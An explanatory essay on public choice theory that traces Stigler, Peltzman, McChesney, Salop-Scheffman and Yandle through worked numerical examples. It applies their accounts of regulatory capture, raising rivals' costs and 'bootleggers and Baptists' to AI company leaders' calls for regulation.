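# Why industries ask to be regulated: the public choice account and its test cases

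## Why a request to be regulated needs explaining

Regulation is the set of government rules on what companies sell, how they make it, what they charge and who may enter a trade. Following these rules costs companies money, because they have to hire people who understand the rules, keep records, change their products or wait for approval before selling. Companies often fight new rules for these reasons, so it is odd when one asks to be regulated. When companies do ask, the rule would often help them. Some economists think they ask because rules can bring profit to established companies, while other observers think the companies may mean what they say about safety.

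The cost of regulation is only part of what needs explaining. A company that thinks its product is dangerous can usually make it safer, or sell less of it, without a law. A law would also bind its competitors, and any explanation of why the company asks for one has to account for that.

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of the four largest artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). One of them, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, asked governments to make the other leading companies match a commitment that Anthropic was making alone (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Yet the companies could in theory slow down at any time, as ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

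### The terms, in one small town

Public choice theory uses economic reasoning, including the assumption of self-interest, to explain what voters, politicians, officials and lobbies do. Shaw's *Public Choice Theory* dates it to the 1950s, when it grew out of the study of taxation and public spending. It became widely known in 1986, when James Buchanan, one of its two leading architects, won the Nobel Prize in economics. Buchanan called it "politics without romance", a phrase William Shughart quotes in his entry on the subject in Econlib's online encyclopedia.

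Public choice economists accept that people care about their families and communities. They assume only that people in politics have the same motives as people buying a house or a car. Shughart's example is a politician who proposes a flood defence. Owners of houses on the floodplain support it, and more strongly if the whole community pays the tax. Owners on high ground vote against it, but have to pay anyway if they lose.

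An imaginary town with fifty taxi drivers illustrates the other terms. A ride across town costs 15 dollars, which covers the fuel, the car and what the driver could earn in another job. The fifty drivers are the incumbents, those already established in the market. The council then decides that nobody may drive a taxi without a permit, and it issues fifty permits. The permit is a barrier to entry, a cost or legal hurdle that keeps newcomers out. The economist George Stigler explained in his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation* that a licence works so well for this purpose because practising the occupation without one is a crime.

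The town grows, but the number of taxis does not, and the fare rises to 18 dollars. The extra 3 dollars are rent, which in economics means income above what someone would earn in a competitive market. Here, a rule creates that rent.

The drivers could have tried to raise the fare without the council's help by forming a cartel, a group of competitors who agree to hold prices up or output down. But any driver who quietly charged 17 dollars would have taken customers from the rest, and competition law usually forbids such agreements. If the council fixes the fare at 18 dollars, the drivers get the cartel's price and the police enforce it. Stigler expected even an industry that had already shut out newcomers to want prices fixed this way, because its members can still compete with one another by expanding. A trucking company, for example, could add trucks under its existing licence.

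Regulatory capture is regulation made or run to serve the industry instead of the public. Suppose a town sets up a taxi commission to check fares, and the commissioners get their cost figures from the taxi owners, meet them every week and hope to work for them one day. The commissioners can come to see fares as the owners do without taking a bribe. Randall Holcombe, an economist at Florida State University, describes the first two of these influences in The Beacon's *Rethinking Regulatory Capture*: the agency depends on the firm for information, and the people on both sides know each other and want to stay on good terms.

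GIS Reports' *The intricacies of regulatory capture* credits Stigler with coining the term "regulatory capture." Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the phrase never appears in his article, and that political scientists and historians had described industries manipulating their regulators since the 1950s. Stigler went further than these earlier writers, who had mostly described industries bending existing agencies to their purposes. He argued that an industry often acquires its regulation from the start.

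The last term, the convenient moment, is a time when a new rule would serve the company that asks for it. The taxi owners might call for compulsory vehicle inspections in the month when a ride-hailing company arrives with older cars, or a week after a fatal crash, when the council is going to act anyway and the owners want a hand in drafting the rule. Karpf (2026) makes a similar point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* about Amodei, who proposed slowing the AI race when, in Karpf's view, his company was winning it. Such timing is weak evidence about motive, since a fatal crash would also make an honest taxi owner start to worry about brakes.

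### A million customers and one company

Whether anyone bothers to ask for a rule, or to oppose it, depends on how its gains and losses are distributed. Holcombe gives the standard arithmetic. If a rule protecting a company transfers 5 dollars to it from each of its one million customers, the company gains 5 million dollars, while each customer loses only 5 dollars.

If a lobbying campaign would raise the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, it is worth up to 1 million dollars to the company. Preventing that increase is worth 1 dollar to each customer, which is less than the value of the time it takes to learn that the rule exists. If one customer wrote to her representative and helped defeat the rule, the other 999,999 would keep their 5 dollars whether they had helped or not. Economists call leaving such work to others free riding. The customers could match the company's million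 by putting in a dollar each, but finding them, persuading them and collecting the money would cost far more than a dollar a head, so only the company has a reason to lobby.

The economist Mancur Olson set out the general argument about concentrated benefits and spread-out costs in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Carrigan and Coglianese count it among the main reasons businesses with large stakes in a rule often get their way.

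Elections do less to correct the imbalance than one might hope, because a voter chooses a representative on dozens of matters at once. In Stigler's day the United States limited oil imports, which by his estimate raised the cost of petroleum products by at least 5 billion dollars a year, or about 25 dollars for each American. He thought that informed voters would have rejected the quotas in a direct vote, but none was held. Stigler argued that a politician who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten enemies who will work for a successor, and gains little from the many people whom each favour harms slightly. Shughart adds that legislators trade votes. He thinks that neither farm subsidies nor barriers to textile imports would pass alone, but that both can pass if the representatives of farm states and textile states support each other's bills.

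Holcombe's real example is the American requirement that motor fuel contain ethanol, which brings corn farmers and processors a large gain at a small cost to each driver. He infers that drivers would prefer fuel without ethanol, since otherwise nobody would need to require it. That is a fair inference about what drivers would buy, but it does not settle whether the requirement is a bad one. Drivers choosing fuel have little reason to consider how their exhaust affects other people, and a rule may be worth having for that reason.

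The arithmetic is also an imperfect guide to who wins. A single company keeps the whole 5 million dollars, but in an industry of a thousand equal firms each would get 5,000 dollars and would be tempted to let the others pay the lobbyist. Stigler conjectured that more concentrated industries can invest more in seeking legislation. Companies with strong reasons to lobby can still lose. Carrigan and Coglianese cite the consumer, civil rights and environmental movements, which won extensive new regulation over industry's objections.

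Those defeats matter here because many safety rules reverse the example, so that a few bear the cost and many share the benefit. Suppose a limit on smoke costs one factory 5 million dollars and gives each of a million neighbours cleaner air worth 6 dollars. The rule produces a net gain of 1 million dollars, yet the factory has a strong reason to fight it and hardly any neighbour has a reason to spend time defending it. On this reasoning, a factory owner's request for the limit needs much more explaining than a request for a tariff. Either the owner gains something from the rule that this calculation leaves out, or the owner wants something besides profit.

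### Motive, merit and beneficiary

Arguments about a company's request to be regulated often confuse three questions that need separate answers: why the company asks, whether the rule is good for the public, and who benefits in the end.

The motive behind a request for regulation doesn't determine whether the rule is good. The taxi owners who want inspections because their new competitor has older cars are acting selfishly, but the inspections may still prevent enough crashes to be worth the money. Another owner, who lost a friend in a crash at night, sincerely asks for a ban on taxis after midnight. People who have been drinking then drive themselves home, and more of them die. Karpf keeps motive and merit separate. He is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that Amodei's concern is genuine, and he agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers of AI worse, but he still objects to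 letting the industry regulate itself.

A regulation can also be worthwhile and still favor some firms over others. Sam Peltzman, an economist who developed Stigler's theory, gives two examples, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). American law requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which may well be good for patients, but large established firms can afford the proof far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

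In both cases incumbents gained an advantage from a rule with a serious public purpose. Whether the public came out ahead depends on how much harm the rule prevented and how much it reduced competition, and knowing who gained is not enough to determine that. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) finds the evidence of private influence on rules overwhelming but rejects the conclusion that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. Carrigan and Coglianese criticize Stigler for assuming that an industry's interest and the public's conflict, when a rule may serve both better than no rule would. They also credit his work with separating the question of why a regulation exists from the question of whether it is justified.

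Knowing who benefited from a rule does not reveal why anyone asked for it. A garage that wins the contract to inspect a town's taxis may never have asked the council to require inspections. GIS Reports observes that complicated regulation brings business to specialised auditors and law firms, whoever wanted it. Companies can also get less from a rule than they expected. Holcombe argues that a company with a legal privilege comes to depend on the politicians who can withdraw it, and so has to keep giving them campaign money and support. In 1967 Florida in effect let Disney run its own local government around Walt Disney World. In 2022, after Disney opposed a bill that the governor and legislature wanted, the legislature repealed the arrangement. Disney had held the privilege for 55 years by then, so the example shows more clearly that a privilege can bring political demands than that those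 demands outweigh the benefits.

On the question of motive, economists and commentators have put forward several explanations:

- The protection explanation is that companies ask for rules in order to gain profit or shelter from competition, for example through a barrier to entry.
- Raising rivals' costs is a form of protection in which a company accepts a costly rule because the rule costs its competitors more.
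- "Bootleggers and Baptists" is the economist Bruce Yandle's name for a coalition between people who profit from a rule and people who want it on moral grounds.
- A defensive request comes from a company that expects regulation in any case and would rather have a rule on its own terms than a harsher one.
- The safety explanation is that companies want a danger reduced and cannot do it alone, because a careful company may lose business to a careless one.
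- The power explanation, which Cowen (2026) applies to the heads of the AI companies in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, is that each of them sincerely believes the world would be best served if his own company won the race.

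## Why industries want regulation: Stigler and Peltzman

The protection explanation grew out of evidence that some regulation did little for customers. In 1962 George Stigler and Claire Friedland studied the effect of state regulation on electricity prices and, according to ProMarket, found no sign that it had lowered them. Stigler at first concluded that regulators were mostly powerless, because customers and investors could go elsewhere. According to the University of Chicago's business school, he gradually gave up that view as other economists followed with their own studies. By 1971 he thought that regulation often worked well for the regulated industry.

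Stigler began with the government's power, which companies lack, to tax people and firms and control how they use their property without their consent. An industry that gets the government to use this power in its favor can raise its profits in ways that no contract or advertising campaign would allow.

### Four things to ask for

The most obvious favour is money. American airlines had received 1.5 billion dollars in airmail subsidies by 1968, some of it for planes that carried no mail. Stigler thought powerful industries usually prefer other favours, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share. His example was the oil import quotas. A cash subsidy of half what they cost the public would have pleased the industry just as much, but refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery, whereas the quotas protected existing companies.

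An industry can also ask the government to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates, yet the number of federally licensed carriers kept falling while the freight they hauled grew. Stigler hypothesized that every industry or occupation with enough political power will try to control entry.

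Industries also seek rules that affect substitutes, the products customers could buy instead, and complements, the products customers use together with the industry's own. Butter producers want the government to hold back margarine and encourage bread. Airlines support federal spending on airports.

The last is price fixing by an official body. American banks at the time could not legally pay interest on ordinary checking accounts, so they did not have to bid against each other for those deposits.

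To get regulation, an industry has to supply a political party with votes and resources, and it rarely gets the rule in the form that would earn it the most. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. The oil import quotas gave the smallest refiners import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily consumption, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Hearings and delays cost money, and outsiders get a say, as when a town fights the closure of an unprofitable railway line. On this account, the largest company in an industry may have less reason to ask for regulation than its smaller competitors.

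### Truck weights and barbers' licences

Stigler tested these ideas on two sets of state laws. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which had begun to take short-distance freight from the railroads. In Texas and Louisiana a truck that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, could carry only 7,000 pounds, while a truck that served one station could carry 14,000.

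Stigler estimated how the weight limit varied with three factors across all the states. He expected looser limits where there were many trucks per 1,000 farm people, because farmers wanted heavy trucks, and where the average rail haul was long, because trucks were less of a threat to long rail journeys. He also expected looser limits where more of the highways had a good surface. He made separate estimates for four-wheel and six-wheel trucks, and in both, all three relationships were in the direction he expected and statistically significant.

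Some of the factors are better evidence of private interests than others. A state that cared only about its roads would also allow heavier trucks on better highways, and Stigler admitted that the causation could run the other way, with states building good roads where trucks were useful. The length of rail hauls is better evidence, because it has little to do with protecting road surfaces. But since the limits applied to truckers and benefited railroads, the test supports the idea that industries seek rules against substitutes without showing an industry acquiring its own regulation.

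To test his theory on occupational licensing, Stigler recorded the year in which each state first regulated entry to a number of occupations. He expected states to license an occupation earlier where it made up a larger share of the workforce, because it had more votes, and where more of its members lived in big cities, because they could organise more easily.

Stigler's licensing results were weak. Nine of the estimated effects were statistically significant, all with the expected sign, but more than half of the estimates were not significant, and many of those had the wrong sign. When he pooled the occupations, an occupation's size made no reliable difference to when it was licensed, but the share of its members living in large cities did. An occupation whose members all lived in large cities would have been licensed about twelve years earlier than one with no members there. His data were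 also poor. He used the number of barbers in 1930, although 14 states had started licensing barbers by 1910.

Stigler compared occupations and found that members of the licensed ones had higher incomes and worked less often for businesses, which have a reason to oppose licensing. Veterinarians, whose customers were livestock farmers, got licences later in states with a lot of livestock. Stigler claimed only a "modicum" of support from these comparisons. ProMarket agrees that the support is modest, and objects that two short case studies with basic regressions cannot support a general theory of regulation.

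### Peltzman's politician

Stigler's theory implies that an industry that gets its way should get the price a monopoly would charge, but regulated prices are usually lower. Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's at Chicago, explained the difference in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) by adding a politician who needs support from both the industry and its customers.

The politician wants the largest possible majority and has wealth to hand out. Favouring more people adds possible supporters, but each then receives less and has less reason to vote or give money, so the politician favours a limited group. The politician also takes less than the maximum from everyone else, because people vote against whoever makes them poorer.

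Peltzman then applied this to a price. Let *M* be the politician's majority, *p* the price and *π* the industry's profit. *M* rises with profit and falls with price. Profit itself depends on the price: it rises as the price goes up from the competitive level, more and more slowly, until it peaks at the monopoly price. The politician chooses the price at which

∂M/∂p + (∂M/∂π) × (∂π/∂p) = 0

The first term, which is negative, is the support the politician loses from customers when the price rises slightly. The second term is the support gained from the industry, which equals the extra profit multiplied by the support each dollar of profit brings. The two terms add up to zero at the price that maximizes the politician's support.

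Suppose that in the taxi town from the previous section, a ride costs 15 dollars to provide. People take 700 rides a day at a fare of 18 dollars, and 100 fewer for every dollar added to the fare. Drivers acting as a single company would charge 20 dollars and earn 2,500 dollars a day above their costs. Suppose also that the mayor gains one unit of support for each dollar of that daily profit and loses 400 units among passengers for each dollar added to the fare. Raising the fare from 17 to 18 dollars lifts profit from 1,600 to 2,100 dollars, so the mayor gains 500 units and loses 400. Raising it to 19 adds only 300 dollars of profit and still loses 400 units, so the mayor sets the fare at 18 dollars.

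A politician who depends on any support from customers will never set the fare as high as the monopoly price. Profit peaks at that price, so a small cut costs the drivers almost nothing and still pleases passengers. The competitive price is also a poor choice as long as the first dollars of profit win more support from drivers than the first fare increase loses from passengers.

Whether an industry gains from regulation depends on the price it charges beforehand. Taxi drivers who compete at 15 dollars gain from regulation, but a monopolist already charging 20 would lose from it and has no reason to ask for it. Peltzman expected politicians to be most interested in regulating very competitive and monopolistic industries, because moving the price there wins the most support.

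### Slumps, booms and the convenient moment

Peltzman also predicted from his model that regulation should lean towards producers when business is bad and towards consumers when it is good.

Suppose demand for taxis falls by 200 rides a day at every fare, and the most profitable fare drops from 20 dollars to 19. If a dollar of profit still won the same support, the mayor would also cut the regulated fare by a dollar, from 18 to 17. But drivers care more about each dollar when their incomes shrink. If a dollar of profit now wins a third more support, the mayor cuts the fare only to 17.50. In a boom with 200 extra rides a day, drivers are comfortable, and a dollar of profit wins less support. If it wins a fifth less, the mayor raises the fare by 50 cents instead of a dollar.

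| Demand for taxis | Most profitable fare | Fare the mayor chooses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slump | $19.00 | $17.50 | $1.50 |
| Normal | $20.00 | $18.00 | $2.00 |
| Boom | $21.00 | $18.50 | $2.50 |

Drivers are poorer in the slump, but the fare is closer to the one they would choose. This gives public choice theory its own explanation for the timing of regulation, because an industry in trouble has more to gain from asking for it and politicians have more to gain from agreeing. Congress regulated entry to trucking in 1935 and to the airlines in 1938, both during the Great Depression. The timing fits this explanation, although Congress also regulated many other things in the 1930s.

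Saka, Ji and Minaudier (2024) ran a larger test in *Political Accountability during Crises*, using financial rules in 88 democracies between 1973 and 2015. They scored each country every year on seven kinds of policy, from 0 for tight state control to 1 for full liberalisation. They compared the five years starting with a financial crisis with other years, separating leaders who could stand for re-election from those barred by a term limit.

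Both kinds of leader tightened the rules after a crisis. Leaders who could run again lowered the average score by about 3 percent, and term-limited leaders lowered it by more than 9 percent. A crisis may call for tighter rules, so the authors looked separately at policies where banks and the public want different things. Term-limited leaders, unlike those facing re-election, made it harder to open a new bank, which protects existing banks. Term-limited leaders also took more banks into state ownership, which the authors count as bailouts. That result is harder to interpret because a bailout can save depositors as well as bankers, and the estimate is less certain. The authors found no significant difference in how strictly banks were supervised.

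The pattern was nearly three times as strong in countries where former politicians often sat on bank boards. Of 534 finance ministers and central bank governors in 32 countries, about 39 percent later took a senior post in private finance. Those who had served under a term-limited leader after a crisis were about 30 percentage points more likely to do so than comparable officials. Banks in countries with such leaders did not become safer or more profitable than banks elsewhere.

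Saka and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects of a crisis. Voters start to pay attention to financial rules, which restrains a politician who needs their votes. Legislatures also become ready to pass new laws, which helps a politician who wants to favour the banks. In Peltzman's terms, a leader who cannot run again loses little when customers are angry, and so moves closer to the price the industry wants.

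The study qualifies Peltzman's prediction, since leaders who still needed votes did not shelter banks from new competitors after a crisis. Because it examines laws and careers, it cannot show who asked for the laws. Its comparisons also do not prove that term limits caused the difference, although party, ideology and the type of government did not account for it in the study's checks.

### Paying to be left alone

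In *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987), the law professor Fred McChesney pointed out that besides selling favours, politicians can raise money by threatening harm, which he called rent extraction. A legislator proposes a tax or rule that would cost an industry a great deal, the industry contributes to campaigns, and the legislator drops the proposal. This leaves no new law to study, which may be why economists had given the practice little attention.

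His main example concerns used cars. In 1975 Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to start work on a rule about used-car warranties. The agency wrote one, and in 1982 Congress vetoed it. Of the 251 legislators who supported the veto and ran again that year, 89 percent received money from the car dealers' association, averaging more than $2,300. The association had not backed 66 of them in 1980. Only 22 percent of the 125 who voted against the veto received anything, and they averaged about $1,000.

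McChesney also cites the brewers, who formed a coalition in 1985 to lobby against a higher beer tax, though nobody was seriously proposing one. Members of the tax-writing committees would attend its monthly meetings and receive $2,000 for appearing.

These payments show that industries spend money to prevent rules. It is less clear whether politicians make the threats in order to collect that money. D. Eric Schansberg, who reviewed McChesney's later book *Money for Nothing* for the Independent Institute, asks why a supporter of gun control would threaten gun owners if the resulting donations go to his opponents. The same question applies to the used-car vote, where the legislators who wanted to keep the rule received the least. Schansberg also asks why industries that know they are being threatened for money don't fund challengers instead of paying the incumbents.

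McChesney argues that the kind of deal a politician makes depends on how easily customers and producers can leave the market. If customers have few alternatives, the politician does better by helping the industry raise prices and sharing in the gain. If producers cannot easily move their money, for instance because they have already built a factory or a brand, threatening them pays better.

Under rent extraction, a company may ask for regulation to avoid a worse rule. Suppose it expects a 60 percent chance of a harsh rule that would cost it 10 million dollars, and it could prevent that rule by supporting a milder one that costs 3 million. Its expected loss from staying silent is 6 million, so it asks for the milder rule, although it would prefer no rule at all. In a press release, this defensive request looks the same as a request for protection.

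A company that already has a protective rule can be in a similar position because, like Disney in Florida, it depends on the politicians who could withdraw the rule. Holcombe adds in The Beacon that politicians create such rules partly to create this dependence, and that repeal can ruin a company. His examples are Eastern, Braniff, Pan American and TWA, airlines that lost their protection from competition in 1978. Braniff stopped flying in 1982, but TWA lasted until 2001, so its failure is harder to attribute to the repeal. The airlines do show that protection can disappear, and a company that asks the government to keep a rule may be trying to avoid a loss more than to make a gain.

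### Deregulation, and rules that industries fought

The end of airline protection is also hard to explain with Stigler's theory. If industries acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit, they should be able to keep it. Yet from the late 1970s Congress removed controls on airlines, railroads and trucking.

In 1989 Peltzman argued that regulation can waste the profit it creates. Airlines that could not compete on fares competed by offering more flights with emptier planes, which raised their costs until they had little profit left to defend. Trucking fits this explanation badly. Trucking companies and the Teamsters, the drivers' union, were a compact group that still had plenty to lose. Both fought the 1980 law that opened their industry to newcomers, but it passed.

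Safety and environmental rules are a larger problem for the theory. Stigler accepted that some regulation, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, hurts the industry that has to obey it, but he regarded such cases as exceptional. He published while the consumer and environmental movements were winning new laws. Richard Posner, a legal scholar sympathetic to the theory, conceded in 1974 that the consumer laws were "not an obvious product of interest group pressures" (quoted in McChesney). Looking back after fifty years, Peltzman agreed that capture fits trucking and occupational licences, but named environmental regulation as perhaps the most prominent problem for it, according to Conversable Economist.

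Peltzman's own model can better explain rules that help consumers, because consumers have influence in it. But this makes the model harder to prove wrong, since whichever side wins, one can say that its support was worth more. The model makes a real prediction only when someone measures each side's strength before the decision, as Stigler tried to do by counting how many barbers lived in cities.

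Economists also tried to rescue the theory by looking for companies that secretly gained from rules their industry seemed to oppose. In a comment published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, Peltzman described one such attempt to find the profit that pollution rules might bring to producers. The rules could create such a profit by raising rivals' costs, for example.

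## How a costly safety rule can profit the company that asks for it

A safety rule can raise a company's profit even though complying with it costs money. This happens when the rule costs competitors so much more that they sell less, and the company gains customers or can charge more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this strategy is profitable.

Economists already knew of another way to hurt a competitor, predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its rival leaves the market and then raises its prices. The company loses money first, and more of it than its smaller victim, for profits that may never come. Raising a rival's costs avoids these problems. It works even if the rival stays, because a company with higher costs sells less right away, and it may be cheap. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which can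 shut out competitors at almost no cost to the company that wanted it.

*Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) takes an older example from the economist Oliver Williamson, in which a large American coal producer allegedly persuaded the miners' union to push up wages across the industry. The leading companies relied more on machines and less on labour than their smaller competitors did. If a mechanised mine needs one hour of work for each ton and a small mine needs four, a wage rise of 3 dollars an hour adds 3 dollars a ton to the first mine's costs and 12 dollars to the second's.

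### Two companies and a safety test

Suppose two companies sell the same product, which costs $40 a unit to make, and the price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. Each company chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the other sells. If one company sells 20 units, the other's profit per unit is $40 minus $1 for each unit it sells, so its total profit is highest when it also sells 20. The price is then $60, and each company earns $20 on each of its 20 units, or $400.

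Now the government requires a safety test on every unit. The test costs 3 dollars a unit for the large company, whose parent group has its own laboratory, and 12 dollars for the small independent company, which has to pay an outside laboratory. The small company cuts its output from 20 units to 13, and the large company expands to 22 to serve some of the customers its competitor no longer supplies. The price rises to 65 dollars. The large company earns 22 dollars on each of its 22 units, or 484 dollars, while the small company's profit falls to 169 dollars.

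The general condition takes a little algebra. Let *c₁* be the company's unit cost and *c₂* its competitor's. The company's best output is half of what remains when its cost and its competitor's output are subtracted from 100:

q₁ = (100 − c₁ − q₂) / 2

The competitor's best output has the same form. Solving the two equations together gives

q₁ = (100 − 2c₁ + c₂) / 3

At this output the company also earns a profit of *q₁* on each unit, so its total profit is *q₁* squared. If a rule adds *a* to the company's unit cost and *b* to its competitor's, the company's output changes by (*b* − 2*a*) / 3, so its profit rises only if *b* is more than twice *a*.

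| Added unit cost, large company | Added unit cost, small company | Price | Large company's profit | Small company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $60 | $400 | $400 |
| 3 | 12 | $65 | $484 | $169 |
| 3 | 6 | $63 | $400 | $289 |
| 3 | 3 | $62 | $361 | $361 |
| 3 | 0 | $61 | $324 | $441 |

The last row shows the reverse case, in which only the large company has to test its products. Its profit falls to 324 dollars while its competitor's rises to 441. The same would happen if the large company started testing voluntarily, since it would pay for the tests and lose customers to a competitor that didn't test.

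The factor of two is specific to this example. The price rises by a third of the sum of the two cost increases, and the company gains if that rise is larger than its own cost increase. Salop and Scheffman derived a similar condition for a different market, where one dominant company sets the price and many small ones accept it. The price the dominant company can charge at its original output has to rise by more than its average cost does. They found this more likely when customers keep buying almost as much at a higher price.

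A rule that passes this test can still be worth having. In the example, the two companies together lose 147 dollars, and their customers lose about 188 through the higher price and the units they no longer buy. If the safety tests prevent more than 335 dollars' worth of accidents, the rule benefits the public overall, although one company also profits.

### When the rule costs every company the same

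Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that much of the early theory dealt with costs that rise with each unit sold. But many rules impose a fixed cost, such as the fee for an annual audit, which is the same however much a company sells. A fixed cost that is equal for two companies can still help one of them if it drives the other out of the market.

Suppose the rule requires each of the two companies to pay 450 dollars for an audit instead of testing every unit. If both stay in business, each still earns 400 dollars before paying for the audit and so loses 50. If one leaves, the other has the market to itself. It sells 30 units at 70 dollars each, earns 900, and keeps 450 after paying for the audit, which is 50 more than it earned before the rule.

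A company could easily misjudge whether such a rule would be profitable. An audit costing less than 400 dollars would cost both companies money without driving either out. One costing more than 500 would leave even the survivor worse off than before. The company might also be the one that leaves, and if that left it with nothing, the 450-dollar rule would be a good bet only if it had at least an 89 percent chance of surviving.

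A company with large reserves is more likely to survive a costly safety rule. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, said in 2018 that a large company has the resources to follow more rules and that doing so may be harder for a small company starting out, according to Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026).

Keeping out a newcomer is different from driving out a competitor. If a third company with the same costs entered the market, each of the three would sell 15 units at 55 dollars and earn 225 dollars. A 250-dollar audit would keep the newcomer out, but if the two existing companies also had to pay for it, each would be left with 150 dollars, less than the 225 it would earn with the newcomer in the market. They gain only if the rule exempts them, so that each keeps its 400 dollars. Lawyers call such an exemption a grandfather clause, and Carrigan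 and Coglianese observe that any rule containing one raises newcomers' relative costs.

A limit on output can even raise the profit of every company in an industry. If the law allowed each of the two companies to sell only 15 units, the price would be 70 dollars and each would earn 450 dollars, as they would in a cartel. Salop and Scheffman found that raising every company's costs can have a similar effect, but only if barriers keep newcomers out, customers keep buying at higher prices, and the rule raises the cost of producing extra units by more than it raises the average cost. The higher cost of extra units gives every company a reason to produce less.

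*Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle, 1999) gives an example of an output limit. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulations to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to logging. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, had employed biologists to search for owl habitat outside its own timberland. It had restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own, but it gained from higher lumber prices. In the first quarter of 1992 it earned $86.6 million, 81 percent more than a year earlier. Lumber prices also depend on home construction, so the owl protections may not explain the whole increase.

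### Bootleggers and Baptists

In the safety test example, the large company gains 84 dollars and the small one loses 231, so the small company has far more reason to lobby against the rule than the large one has to lobby for it. Customers lose too. Salop and Scheffman's 1986 paper avoids this problem by assuming that the company can choose the rule itself. A real company has to persuade a legislature or an agency, and it needs allies who want the rule for other reasons.

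Bruce Yandle's theory concerns those allies. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, to review proposed regulations. He expected to have to teach the regulators economics, but many already knew a good deal. He was more surprised that some company representatives did not oppose costly rules and even worried that he might get rid of them.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) is named after two groups that supported American laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

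Each group gives politicians something they need. The Baptists give a public, moral reason for the law, so voters can feel good about supporting it. The bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on quiet lobbying and on helping politicians get elected. Yandle argues that neither a moral appeal nor campaign money is enough alone.

Baptists might also have supported a ban on drinking at home on Sundays, but bootleggers would not, because they wanted less competition, not less drinking. So a bootlegger usually cares more about a rule's details than its principle.

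Yandle claims that social regulation lasts when both the Baptists and the bootleggers demand it. The Baptists watch for violations at their own expense, which also protects the bootleggers' market. Regulators are content because a simple ban is easy to administer. Anyone who wants to repeal the law has to answer a moral argument as well as outspend an industry.

Laws that suit both groups can still fail. Yandle noted in 1983 that saloons were usually open on Sundays. National Prohibition also suited both groups, but it ended in 1933 after thirteen years. Yandle thought a company could lose interest in its protection when technology or prices changed. AT&T, for example, had a regulated telephone monopoly, but computers and satellites eventually made the businesses closed to it more attractive than that monopoly.

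### Why sincere allies help

A company gains most from allies who believe in the rule. McLaughlin, Smith and Sobel (2019), in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the risks of rent seeking*, argue that a company caught seeking a favour for itself risks a public scandal, and that money alone can't remove that risk. They cite Amazon, which dropped its plan for a second headquarters in New York City after a backlash against $3 billion in public subsidies. A moral argument lowers the risk, but voters are less likely to believe advocates whom a company has paid for their support.

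Companies can still help advocates. McLaughlin and colleagues cite a 1990 model by the economist Jason Shogren in which bootleggers have a reason to fund Baptists because doing so gives the bootleggers moral cover. The funding can increase the Baptists' budget without changing their beliefs. The Baptists' sincerity is therefore weak evidence of whether the company that joins them wants profit or safety.

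McLaughlin and colleagues also tested whether moral cover makes lobbying more productive. They divided federal agencies into social regulators, which cover areas such as health and the environment, and economic regulators, which control things like prices and market entry. Moral arguments should be easier to find for social rules. They then compared lobbying by 29 industries between 1998 and 2012 with the number of restrictions in each agency's rules, weighted by how likely the rules were to concern each industry.

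After an industry increased its lobbying, its social regulation rose relative to its economic regulation. When the running total of an industry's lobbying grew by an extra 10 percent, the gap between the two widened by about 2 percent. Campaign contributions had a smaller effect in the same direction.

The finding fits Yandle's theory, but the same pattern could appear if industries that expected strict environmental rules lobbied hard against them and got them anyway. The researchers acknowledge that regulation could be causing the lobbying. They argue that the pattern would still reflect the risk of scandal in that case, but it wouldn't show that industries were obtaining rules they wanted. They counted restrictions without recording whom each one helped, so the data can't show whether a company lobbied for a rule or against it.

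### The AI companies as bootleggers

Yandle has applied his theory to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who asked a Senate committee in May 2023 for an agency to license AI systems. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle writes that Altman's warnings about the technology supply the Baptist part of the coalition. He allows that the appeal may be altruistic ("who can know?"), but he also calls Altman a potential bootlegger, because a company that helps write the standards for everyone else could gain a first-mover advantage.

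He notes that Microsoft and Google soon called for regulation too, and thinks the companies are heading towards a comfortable cartel. He also worries about the regulatory "sandbox", in which companies try out new products together with regulators. Competitors could use it to learn what the others are developing, which would weaken their incentive to invent. He expects major advances to come from countries and companies that refuse to take part.

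Altman differs from the original bootleggers because he makes the moral argument himself. Yandle had seen corn growers do the same in 1998, when members of Congress from oil states were attacking the ethanol subsidy. The growers marked Earth Day by promoting ethanol as a remedy for global warming. Yandle called such companies bootleggers in Baptist costumes. They are less convincing than real Baptists because anyone can see what they stand to gain.

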